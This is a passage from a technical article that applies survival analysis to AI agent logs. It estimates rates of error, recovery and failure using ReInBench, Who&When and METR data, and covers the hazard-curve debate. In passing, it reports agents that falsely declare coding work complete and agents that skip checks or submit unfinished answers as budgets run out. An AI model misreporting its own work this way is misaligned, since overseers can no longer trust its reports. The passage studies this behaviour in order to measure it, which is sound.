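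### Runs that end before the next test

Dementia studies have a similar problem with deaths. Joly, Commenges and colleagues (2002), in *A penalized likelihood approach for an illness-death model with interval-censored data*, point out that a person can develop dementia after one visit and die before the next, so nobody records the illness. An analysis that treats such a death as the end of observation for a healthy person underestimates how often dementia begins.

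An agent run can go wrong after its last passing test and crash before the next one. A run that submits an answer usually gets a final test that shows its state at the end, but a crashed run may not. Crashes can be common. Wang and colleagues found that a provider's content filter had stopped 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

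Suppose a clean run makes an error with probability 0.02 per step and crashes with probability 0.01. A run in error crashes with probability 0.10 per step, and the agent never repairs anything. Of 1,000 ten-step intervals that start clean:

| During the interval | Intervals | Result of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| No error and no crash | 737 | pass |
| Error but no crash | 111 | fail |
| Crash while clean | 88 | no test |
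| Crash while in error | 64 | no test |

There are 175 errors, but the tests find only 111. Counting crashed runs as clean up to the crash and dating the other errors to the tests gives an apparent q of 0.012. A common shortcut is to place each error in the middle of its interval and drop crashed runs from the count after their last passing test. This gives 0.014, still well below 0.02. *A regularized multi-state model for covariate selection with interval-censored survival data* (2025) warns that the same shortcut biases both the incidence of dementia and the estimated effects of risk factors. For agents, the shortcut could make a model that crashes often look less prone to error.

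The illness–death likelihood adds up both explanations of a crash. Let c be the crash probability for a clean run and b the one for a run in error. If a run crashes at the sixth step after a passing test, its contribution since that test is

$$P_{CC}(5)\,c+P_{CE}(5)\,b,$$

where the first factor in each term is the probability that the run was clean, or in error, after five steps. Here the two terms are 0.0086 and 0.0077, so there is a 47% chance that the run was in error when it crashed.

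The test results are enough to estimate all three probabilities. Of the runs in error at one test, 35% are still running at the next, and 0.35 is 0.90^10, so b is 0.10. Of the clean runs, 73.7% pass the next test, so q + c is 0.03. Given these values, only q = 0.02 makes 11.1% of clean runs fail the next test. This assumes that hidden errors cause crashes as often as errors the agent has seen in a test result.

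The formulas in Commenges also apply when recovery is possible. The msm software sums over the unknown state before death in the same way. Joly and colleagues let the rates vary smoothly with age by subtracting a roughness penalty from the log-likelihood. CRAN's *Estimation of Smooth Hazard Models for Interval-Censored Data* (2024) describes an R package that fits such models.

### When rereading the log is enough

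Interval methods are unnecessary if the records are dense enough. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* uses medical records in which 81% of dementia patients had seen a physician in the 60 days before diagnosis. The paper describes interval censoring as a minor concern in these records, unlike in studies that screen people years apart. A complete agent log is even denser, so someone who knows that the test at step 20 failed can read back and find the mistake at step 13.

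Dating the first error requires a log that shows the state. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably identify the responsible step from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs and a way to rerun them. With the complete record, an automated method found the human-labelled step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the figure to 33%. If part of the state is missing, the first error can be dated to the interval between the last step known to be clean and the first known to be in error.

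Readers can also disagree. In their first round of labels, Chen and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for agreement on the step, where 1 is perfect. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for coding agents. In *ReCast* (2026), the votes of three language models were unanimous in only 766 of 1,496 failed runs. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), annotators mark a range of steps around the critical one, and an analyst could use that range in Turnbull's estimator. It is less reliable than a range between a passed and a failed test, because the annotator may have chosen the wrong part of the log.

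An interval makes sense only when readers disagree about when the same error occurred. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined 29 Who&When runs and found the labels uncertain in 14. Nine of these contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a run whose label marks an early gap in information, although the agents' later lack of progress mattered more. A run like this needs several dates for errors and recoveries, because one wide interval would hide the transitions between them.

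Labels with similar names may also mark different transitions. Chen and colleagues label the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to check it misses the error, they choose the second agent's step. That step marks the move from error to failure, so an analyst who used it as the onset of error would record no time in the error state.

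The annotators for *TrajAudit* replaced the labelled step with a corrected one to see whether the outcome changed. *DoVer* automates this and turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at research questions into successes. A success shows that the run was still recoverable at that step, but correcting a later step might also have worked, so these reruns are better for dating lock-in than onset. Since a model may act differently each time, the analyst should also rerun from the same step without the correction.

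### Why failed runs alone cannot give the error rate

Even with perfect dates, a collection of failed runs such as Who&When can't show how often agents make errors. Suppose one agent makes an error in 20% of its runs and never repairs it, while another makes one in 80% of its runs and repairs three out of four. Both fail in 20% of their runs, and every failed run contains one unrepaired error. Their failed logs could look the same, and knowing the overall failure rate wouldn't help tell the agents apart.

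The missing errors are common in practice. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of the 610 successful runs (about 433) recovered from at least one error. These runs make up roughly 27% of all runs with an error.

Selection also affects the timing of errors. The median origin at 0.18 of the run doesn't prove that agents are most error-prone at the start. If fatal errors arrive at a constant rate in runs of fixed length, the first one tends to come before the middle, and its median position is 0.18 when the rate averages about 3.7 fatal errors per run. At that rate, an agent would fail 98% of its runs. This seems too high for most benchmarks but not for their hardest tasks, which supply many of the failures.

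The remedy is to annotate some successful runs and weight them. Suppose an agent fails 300 of 1,000 runs. The analyst annotates all the failures and a random 70 of the 700 successes, then counts each of those successes ten times:

| | Errors started | Clean steps | Repairs | Steps in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 failures | 330 | 2,400 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 70 successes | 50 | 1,900 | 50 | 250 |
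| Weighted total | 830 | 21,400 | 530 | 8,500 |

The failures alone give q = 0.14 and r = 0.005, while the weighted totals give q = 0.039 and r = 0.062.

Weighting requires every kind of run to have some chance of entering the sample. *Failure as a Process* includes successes but leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally. If those runs were more often in error than the rest, weighting the remaining runs cannot correct for their absence.

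## ReInBench: recovery times when runs stop early

Measuring how long an agent takes to recover from an error requires knowing the step where the error began and the step where the agent repaired it. *When to Intervene?* introduces ReInBench, a dataset that records both steps for most of its recoveries. But nearly half of the errors in ReInBench were still unresolved when the run ended, so their recovery times are unknown.

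### Three dates for each error

ReInBench contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. In 986 of the runs, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 attempted tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in browsers and desktop applications. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted tasks on websites. The team took the runs from two existing collections and added the labels.

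Each error has up to three time points. Onset is the first step at which the error appears. Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something clearly aimed at fixing it. Recovery is the first step at which the run's state meets a criterion that the annotators wrote for that error. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field, then typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8 to resume the search.

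Recovery doesn't require the agent to recognize its mistake, and in 172 of the 725 recoveries the annotators found no step at which it did. For example, an agent might stop switching back and forth between two product pages and choose the right product. If an agent tries several repairs before one works, the attempts all belong to the same error, but an error that returns after a successful repair counts as a new one.

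Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs independently. Automatic checks and a further model review then flagged doubtful labels. Three researchers checked every label against the log. When the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels, so they may have overlooked some errors that both models missed. The web logs lack screenshots and full page contents, so some repairs may have left no evidence, which would make recovery look rarer on the web than it was.

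### Why the recovery share is not a rate

The agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in the OSWorld tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in the web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps in the OSWorld tasks and three in the web tasks, and the longest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. These times leave out 59 OSWorld recoveries without a clear start or end.

Neither percentage is a recovery rate, because an error near the end of a run has little time to recover. Suppose that r is 0.20 at every step and that only the step budget ends a run. An error with k steps left then recovers with probability 1 − 0.8^k, which is 36% for two steps and 89% for ten. If errors are equally likely to begin at any step, the share that recovers depends heavily on the budget:

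| Step budget | Share of errors that recover |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% |

The agent is equally good at repairing errors in all four rows. Some of the gap between the OSWorld and web tasks could therefore come from the length of the runs. *When to Intervene?* doesn't report the step budgets or how the runs with unrepaired errors ended, so an analyst would need the runs themselves, not just the published totals, to correct the shares.

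The medians have a different problem, since they cover only the errors that the agents repaired. In the web tasks, the agents repaired fewer than half of the errors, so there is no step by which they had repaired half. In the OSWorld tasks, half of all errors equals about 91% of the repaired ones, so the agents reached that point near the 91st percentile of the repair times, probably well beyond two steps.

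The longest recoveries also suggest that r is not constant. If every error had the same chance of ending at each step, and the median recovery took two steps, the longest of 600 recoveries would take around 20 steps, not the observed 78. Either recovery becomes less likely the longer an error lasts, or some errors are much harder to repair than others.

Using these labels for prediction raises the same issue. The team trained a model, ReCoF, to predict at the onset of an error whether the agent will recover without help. The training labels count an error as not recovered if the budget ends the run before the agent recovers. ReCoF's inputs include the step where the error occurred, so it may partly learn which errors come too late in the run. Someone deciding whether to intervene would rather know which errors the agent couldn't repair even with more time.

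### Four ways for an error to end

An error can stop being observable in four ways:

| Ending | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent recovers | The event of interest |
| The agent gives up or declares success | Competes with recovery |
| The run crashes | Competes if the error made the crash more likely; censors if the cause was unrelated |
| The budget runs out | Censors recovery |

An agent that chooses to stop can no longer recover, while a budget cut-off interrupts an agent that would have continued. A crash can resemble either case, depending on its cause. It is a consequence of the error if the agent's mistake filled the disk, but a network failure is probably unrelated to the error.

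How to treat a cut-off also depends on the question. A company that will run the agent with the same 100-step budget may only want to know what share of errors the agent repairs within that budget. In that case, a cut-off counts as an unrepaired error, and the raw share is the right answer. To estimate what would happen with a larger budget, the analyst should treat the cut-off as censoring.

A developer might instead want to know how many errors the agent would repair if the scaffold stopped it from quitting early. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes such a scaffold, which makes the agent take at least 15 steps on each OSWorld task. To estimate this, the analyst could treat stops as censoring too, but this assumes that the agents that stopped would have recovered as often as those that carried on. The assumption is doubtful for an agent that declared success, since it probably hadn't noticed the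 error.

Agents often stop before their time runs out. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models chains of coding requests with a limit of two to four hours per request. Only 12% of the failed requests ran to within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of the failures, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped with a median of 66 minutes left.

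Limits ended most runs in *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models programming puzzles and limited time, cost and the number of model requests. Of 1,500 runs, 784 reached one of these limits. The proportion can also vary by model within a benchmark. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 361 OSWorld tasks with one standard interface and a 100-step limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 148 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 29 and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. Gemini's figure fell to 93 with an interface that let the agent do more per step. Censoring by the step limit would therefore affect Gemini's recovery times much more than Claude's.

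Few evaluations record enough to make these distinctions. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 merge running out of budget with failure and only ten fully separate the two.

Some errors don't fit neatly into any of the four endings. An error may become irreversible while the run continues, as it did after lock-in in the coding failures. Irreversibility also competes with recovery, but ReInBench doesn't label it. Other errors turn out not to matter. The agent still completed the task in 20.6% of the ReInBench runs in which it recovered from none of its errors. An analyst may want to remove such errors or give them a separate ending.

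### Hazards and cumulative incidence

The cause-specific hazard of recovery is the probability that the agent recovers at a particular step, given that the error is still unresolved and the run is still going. Stopping has its own cause-specific hazard. In the three-state matrix, r is the hazard of recovery, assumed to be the same at every step.

The estimate at each step is again the number of events, here recoveries, divided by the number of errors still under observation. An error leaves that group when the agent stops (a competing event) or the budget runs out (censoring), so the estimate is the same in both cases. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* likewise counts a censored run's moves up to the cut-off but no exit. It describes the resulting exit probabilities as conservative when many runs are censored. But cut-offs that are independent of how the runs are going shouldn't bias these probabilities,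 because every step before a cut-off was a chance to exit.

The distinction matters when the analyst converts hazards into the probability of recovering by a certain step, which is called the cumulative incidence of recovery. The Aalen–Johansen estimate of it is

$$F(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}S(s-1)\,\frac{d_s}{n_s},\qquad S(s)=\prod_{u=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{d_u+g_u}{n_u}\right).$$

Here n_s is the number of errors under observation at step s, d_s is the number that recover and g_s is the number that end because the agent stops. S(s) estimates the probability that neither has happened by step s, starting from S(0) = 1. Each term in the sum multiplies the probability that the error is still unresolved by the hazard of recovery at the next step. Bouke proposes this estimator for agent logs. Earlier survival analyses of agents, such as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), covered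 only one kind of event.

This example uses ten invented errors, with time measured in steps since onset. The agents recover from five of them, at steps 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They stop without recovering from two, at steps 2 and 4, and the budget cuts off the other three at steps 2, 3 and 5. The log for an error cut off at step 2 includes step 2, so that error still belongs in the count for that step.

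| Step | Under observation | Recoveries | Stops | Cut-offs | Unresolved before the step | Added to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.188 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.525. The same calculation for stops gives 0.2875, and the remaining 0.1875 is the probability that the error is still unresolved after step 5. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from these data what would happen in those unresolved cases.

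The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which is standard for a single kind of event, multiplies the probabilities of not recovering at each step. If the analyst treats stops as censoring, this gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45, and one minus that is 0.55. The same ten errors therefore have several possible "recovery probabilities":

| Calculation | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries divided by all errors | 0.50 | Recovery within these particular budgets |
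| Aalen–Johansen | 0.525 | Recovery within five steps if the budget didn't intervene |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, stops as censoring | 0.55 | Recovery within five steps if agents also never stopped |

The estimates differ in how they handle errors that drop out before a recovery. Each error starts with a weight of 0.1. When the budget cuts off one error at step 2, Aalen–Johansen in effect divides its weight among the four that remain, so each counts as 0.125. The recovery at step 3 adds 0.125 to the 0.4 from the first two steps, for a total of 0.525. One minus Kaplan–Meier also redistributes the weight of the error that ended with a stop, so each remaining error counts as 0.15 and the total is 0.55.

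Dropping the cut-off errors would again make recovery look too common, at 5/7 (0.71). With only ten errors, even the raw share has a standard error of about 0.16, so the differences between the first three estimates are far smaller than the uncertainty. In a large dataset, such differences can matter a great deal. For example, if recovery and stopping each have a hazard of 0.05 per step, half of all errors eventually end in recovery, but one minus Kaplan–Meier would approach 100%.

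Cumulative incidence also depends on how readily the agent gives up. Suppose two agents both have r = 0.20, but one stops with probability 0.05 per step and the other with probability 0.20. Given enough time, the first recovers from 80% of its errors and the second from 50%, although both are equally good at repairing errors while they keep working. ReInBench's recovery shares for the three OSWorld models range from 46% to 66%, and differences in stopping could explain some of that range. An analyst should therefore report the hazards of recovery and stopping as well as the cumulative incidence.

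### When budget cut-offs are informative

All these estimates assume independent censoring. A limit on tokens or money often breaks this assumption, because struggling runs tend to use more of both.

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that failed attempts at code repair cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the agent. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), failing runs also produced more output tokens than passing runs at the same stage of a task, though the paper cautions that a difficult situation could cause both the extra output and the failure. The cause makes little difference for censoring, because estimates from the remaining runs will be too optimistic if runs that are less likely to recover reach the limit in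 fewer steps.

The bias can be large. Suppose 50 errors are easy, with a 0.40 chance of recovery at each step, and 50 are hard, with a 0.05 chance. Suppose also that agents never stop on their own. Without a token limit, about 70% of the errors would recover within ten steps. If a token limit cuts off every remaining hard error after step 3, the data from step 4 onwards include only easy errors, and the Aalen–Johansen estimate of the share that recover within ten steps is 98%.

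If the log contains information about which errors are hard, the analyst can correct some of this bias with inverse probability of censoring weighting. For example, if the limit cuts off half of the hard errors after step 3, the analyst can count each remaining hard error twice from then on. This doesn't work if the limit cuts off all the hard errors, because there are none left to weight.

Measuring time in tokens instead of steps may help when every run has the same token limit, but the recovery rate is then per token instead of per step. Steps and tokens are not interchangeable, even for a single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that the most expensive runs of a coding problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so the same dollar limit could stop two runs at very different steps.

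Even a fixed step budget can cause bias when runs contain several errors. Recovery time is measured from the onset of each error. A run that spends 60 of its 100 steps repairing its first error has at most 40 left for the second. If agents that are slow to repair one error are also slow to repair the next, the budget will cut off slow second recoveries more often than quick ones. ReInBench has 1,403 errors in 727 runs, so this bias may well affect it. Errors that begin late may also be harder to repair for other reasons. As a partial check, an analyst can compare the recovery hazards of early and late errors in the first few steps after onset.

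An agent that knows its remaining budget may hurry, skip a check or submit an unfinished answer as the limit approaches. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, the scaffold shows the agent its remaining tokens after every step and instructs it to plan accordingly. Bouke points out that a limit fixed in advance still allows valid estimates up to that limit, even if the agent knows about it. But in that case the agent's hazards may depend on the number of steps left, so the estimates may not apply to a different budget. In Bouke's audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations don't state whether the agent was told its budget.

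Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested the effect of showing web search agents a running count of their tool calls. Without the count, raising the limit for each tool from 10 calls to 100 increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches only from 7.9 to 14.2, and its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%. With the count, its accuracy was 12.8% at the 10-call limit. Raising the limit had little effect without the count because most of those runs ended when the agent stopped on its own.

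Agents can run out of budget before finishing even when they can track it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had budget-tracking tools and a warning that the run would end at the limit. The token limit still ended 21 of 60 runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required file. In the other 13, the agent had already delivered it, so the cut-off didn't censor those runs if delivery is the event of interest. A log should record the outcome and the reason for stopping separately.

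### Time to task success

The same methods apply to the time an agent takes to complete its task. Success is the event of interest, a wrong final answer is a competing event, and a run that exhausts its budget is censored. If we treated wrong answers as censoring too, we would estimate how often agents would succeed if they could never submit a wrong answer, which people rarely want to know.

Step budgets are easier to handle for success than for recovery, because the clock for success starts at the beginning of the run. If every run has a budget of 100 steps, the budget cuts none of them off before step 100, so the share of runs that have succeeded by then is the cumulative incidence. The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the same figure. It becomes useful when budgets differ between runs or when unrelated crashes end some runs early.

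No estimator can determine from these runs alone what would happen after step 100. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks. With a 100-step limit, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks and reached the limit on 39%. From these figures alone, its eventual success rate could have been anywhere from 44.5% to about 84%, depending on how many of the runs cut off by the limit would have succeeded. With a 200-step limit, its success rate was much higher.

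Smaller Qwen 3.5 models did not make similar gains on the same web tasks. In *Codoku*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a limit on 33 of the 100 large puzzles, but doubling all three limits produced only eight more solutions. Scoring every cut-off as a permanent failure would therefore be a serious mistake for Opus on the web tasks but a much smaller one for GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzles.

Extra steps may also help only up to a point. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research agents, compares limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Success rose between 5 and 10 calls, as fewer runs ended before the agent had finished gathering evidence and recovering from mistakes. Success changed little between 10 and 15. Most of the remaining failures seemed to come from misusing the evidence, which more tool calls did not fix.

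Differences like these can change the ranking of agents. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, scores the same runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. As the limit increased, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent, and the order of the agents changed. A curve of success against steps would show where one agent overtakes another, which a score at a single limit would not.

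## METR's run data: what success and failure alone can show

Labelling steps is expensive, so many public datasets record only whether each run succeeded. METR has released tens of thousands of such results, and analysts have used them to argue about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. But even if the three-state model were exactly right and we knew the step at which every run failed, we could learn surprisingly little about q, r and b from outcomes alone.

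### Two agents with the same failure times

Let T be the number of steps until a run fails. Its generating function is the sum of P(T = n)zⁿ over all n, so the coefficient of zⁿ is the probability of failing at exactly step n. Write G_C for the function of a run that is now clean and G_E for that of a run in error. Each step contributes one factor of z, after which the run continues from its new state:

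$$G_C=z\,[(1-q)G_C+qG_E],\qquad G_E=z\,[rG_C+(1-r-b)G_E+b].$$

Solving the first equation for G_E and substituting it into the second gives

$$G_C(z)=\frac{qb\,z^2}{1-(2-s)z+(1-s+qb)z^2},\qquad s=q+r+b.$$

The three rates enter only through their sum, s, and the product qb. Two agents that share these two numbers have the same chance of failing at every step, however different their rates are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
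|---|---|---|
| Error rate q | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Recovery rate r | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Fatality rate b | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| q + r + b | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| qb | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Failed by step 100 | 36% | 36% |
| Mean steps to failure | 220 | 220 |
| Mean number of errors, including the fatal one | 6.0 | 2.1 |

Agent A makes errors three times as often as agent B but repairs five out of six. Agent B repairs about half.

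Agents with other rates would have the same failure times. With the sum fixed at 0.33 and the product at 0.0015, q can be anything from 0.0046 to 0.325. Since r is zero at both ends of that range and positive in between, even unlimited data on failure times couldn't show whether the agent ever repairs an error.

Statisticians already know this problem from phase-type distributions, which describe the time a Markov chain takes to reach its end state. *On the Non-uniqueness of Representations of Coxian Phase-Type Distributions* (2019) describes fitting algorithms that move between different sets of rates because they give the same distribution. *Identifying Markov chain models from time-to-event data* (2023) requires a chain with N hidden states to have 2N − 1 independent rates for event times to determine them. The three-state model meets this requirement, with two hidden states (clean and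 in error) and three rates. Failure times still don't determine those rates, because a clean run has to pass through the error state before it can fail, which leaves the distribution of failure times with only two free parameters.

### What would separate them

Labelled states for some of the runs would be enough. If annotators find 30 errors in 1,000 clean steps, q is about 0.03. The failure times then give b = 0.0015/0.03 = 0.05 and r = 0.33 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.25, which is agent A. Ten errors would point to agent B. The 95% margin of error on q = 0.03 is about 0.01 if the steps are independent, so 1,000 steps should separate these two agents. (If a judge supplies the labels, the analyst must first correct for its mistakes, as in the hidden Markov model.)

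Checking once whether each run is in error can also distinguish the two agents. Among the runs still going at step 100, about 9% of agent A's and 3% of agent B's are in error. Alternatively, the experimenter could start some runs from a known error. Agent A would then fail at the next step 5% of the time, and agent B 15%.

A benchmark that checks the final answer usually counts a run as a success only if it is clean at the end, not just if it has survived. If the benchmark stopped every run at step 100 and passed only the clean ones, agent A would pass 58% of the time and agent B 62%. In principle, all three rates could be calculated from the pass rates at every length, starting with the pass rate after one step, which is 1 − q. But the calculation needs the same work cut off at many known lengths, which real benchmarks don't provide. The two agents' pass rates also never differ by more than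 six percentage points, and even modest differences in difficulty between tasks could hide a gap that small.

### METR's runs and the time-horizon curve

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Its first data release had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and related research. METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 in January 2026. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four engineers attempt a task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks in the second release, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Estimates are especially common for long tasks. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

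Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each model that gives the probability of success on tasks of human time t:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

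The data contain outcomes at different task lengths but no failure times. To apply survival analysis, an analyst measures time in human minutes and treats S(t) as the probability that a run has "survived" to minute t. The analyst then asks how the hazard, the risk of failing in the next minute, changes with t.

### The case for a constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

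The exponential curve appeals mainly because it is simple, with one parameter where METR's has two. Ord judged by eye that it fitted about as well overall. If success halves at a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's own figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The curve would also arise naturally if a long task is a chain of parts that must all succeed, as in the p^N calculation, with the same independent risk of failure in every minute.

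People seemed to behave differently. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on fewer than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, but that is the figure for six.)

A constant hazard of failure is compatible with frequent repair or with none. Ord also took it as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, but this doesn't follow. In the three-state model, Agent A repairs five-sixths of its errors, yet its hazard of failure climbs to 0.0045 per step by step 11 and then levels off at 0.0046, so its failure times look almost exactly like those produced by a constant hazard.

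### The case for a declining hazard

Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard to change by fitting a Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where s now sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as t grows, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6 the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

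Declining hazards are common elsewhere. A newborn faces a higher risk of death than a ten-year-old, and a machine with a manufacturing defect tends to break early. An agent that has understood the task and set up its work correctly might likewise be past the point where it is most likely to fail. Hamilton suggested that people have a lower κ than agents because they correct their errors better.

This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to withdraw the claim of a constant hazard. The deciding evidence was that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull curve's better fit would have been weak evidence on its own, since the curve has an extra parameter.

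Switching from a constant hazard to a Weibull curve matters most when estimating horizons at high success rates. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about three seconds under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

The data don't clearly favor the Weibull curve over METR's log-logistic curve, however. By Hamilton's criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, each curve fit better for seven models. A March research note from METR (2026) found that both predicted about equally well on task families left out of the fitting. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle and differ at the ends, where there are few data. Ord calculates that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic curve's.

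A low κ can also come from problems with the data, because in a Weibull fit a shallower curve means a smaller κ. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those few failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the curve became much steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The human times also contain large errors, which flatten the curve too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

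Hamilton also cautioned that long tasks are usually harder, so the data can't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

### Constant hazards that look like a declining one

Differences between tasks of the same length create a subtler problem. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.002 per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.02.

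| Task length (minutes) | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Hazard implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0110 |
| 30 | 94% | 55% | 75% | 0.0086 |
| 60 | 89% | 30% | 59% | 0.0066 |
| 120 | 79% | 9% | 44% | 0.0039 |
| 240 | 62% | 1% | 31% | 0.0022 |

The hazard in the last column falls to a fifth of its starting value. At four hours the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so making them longer barely lowers its success rate on them, and the average curve declines at the slow rate of the easy tasks. Biostatisticians call such unrecorded differences frailty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

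With the right spread of hazards, the mixture reproduces METR's curve exactly. If β = 1 and the tasks' hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, averaging their survival curves gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h\,e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h}.$$

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses classical results to show that the same is possible for every β up to 1, and for every Weibull curve with κ up to 1. Zhao then lets the hazard within each task change as well. Task i has its own difficulty Z_i, and the agent completes it with probability

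$$p_i=e^{-Z_i(t_i/s)^k}.$$

Here k is the shape within a single task, while Hamilton's κ is the shape of the average over many tasks. Any k at least as large as κ can produce the same average curve, given a suitable spread of task difficulties. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is 0.6 or more, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and very unequal difficulty, fitting a Weibull curve gave κ = 0.53.

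This doesn't prove Hamilton's reading wrong, because a k between 0.6 and 1 still means a declining hazard. But METR's tasks clearly differ in difficulty at a given length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if outcomes depended only on the model and the human time, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures). The actual figure is 83%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates this spread in difficulty with a model from educational testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute on randomly chosen tasks, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate.

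Some of that spread may not reflect real differences in difficulty. In a comment on Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR noted that the model pooled tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times, so errors in the estimates would look like differences between tasks. The statistician's model kept the two groups separate and gave much longer 80% horizons.

In Wang and colleagues' terms, S(t) gives at best the marginal hazard, which is averaged over everything that varies between runs. The path-level hazard is how the risk develops within one task. The dispute arose from treating the marginal hazard as if it were the path-level hazard.

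### What a second run adds

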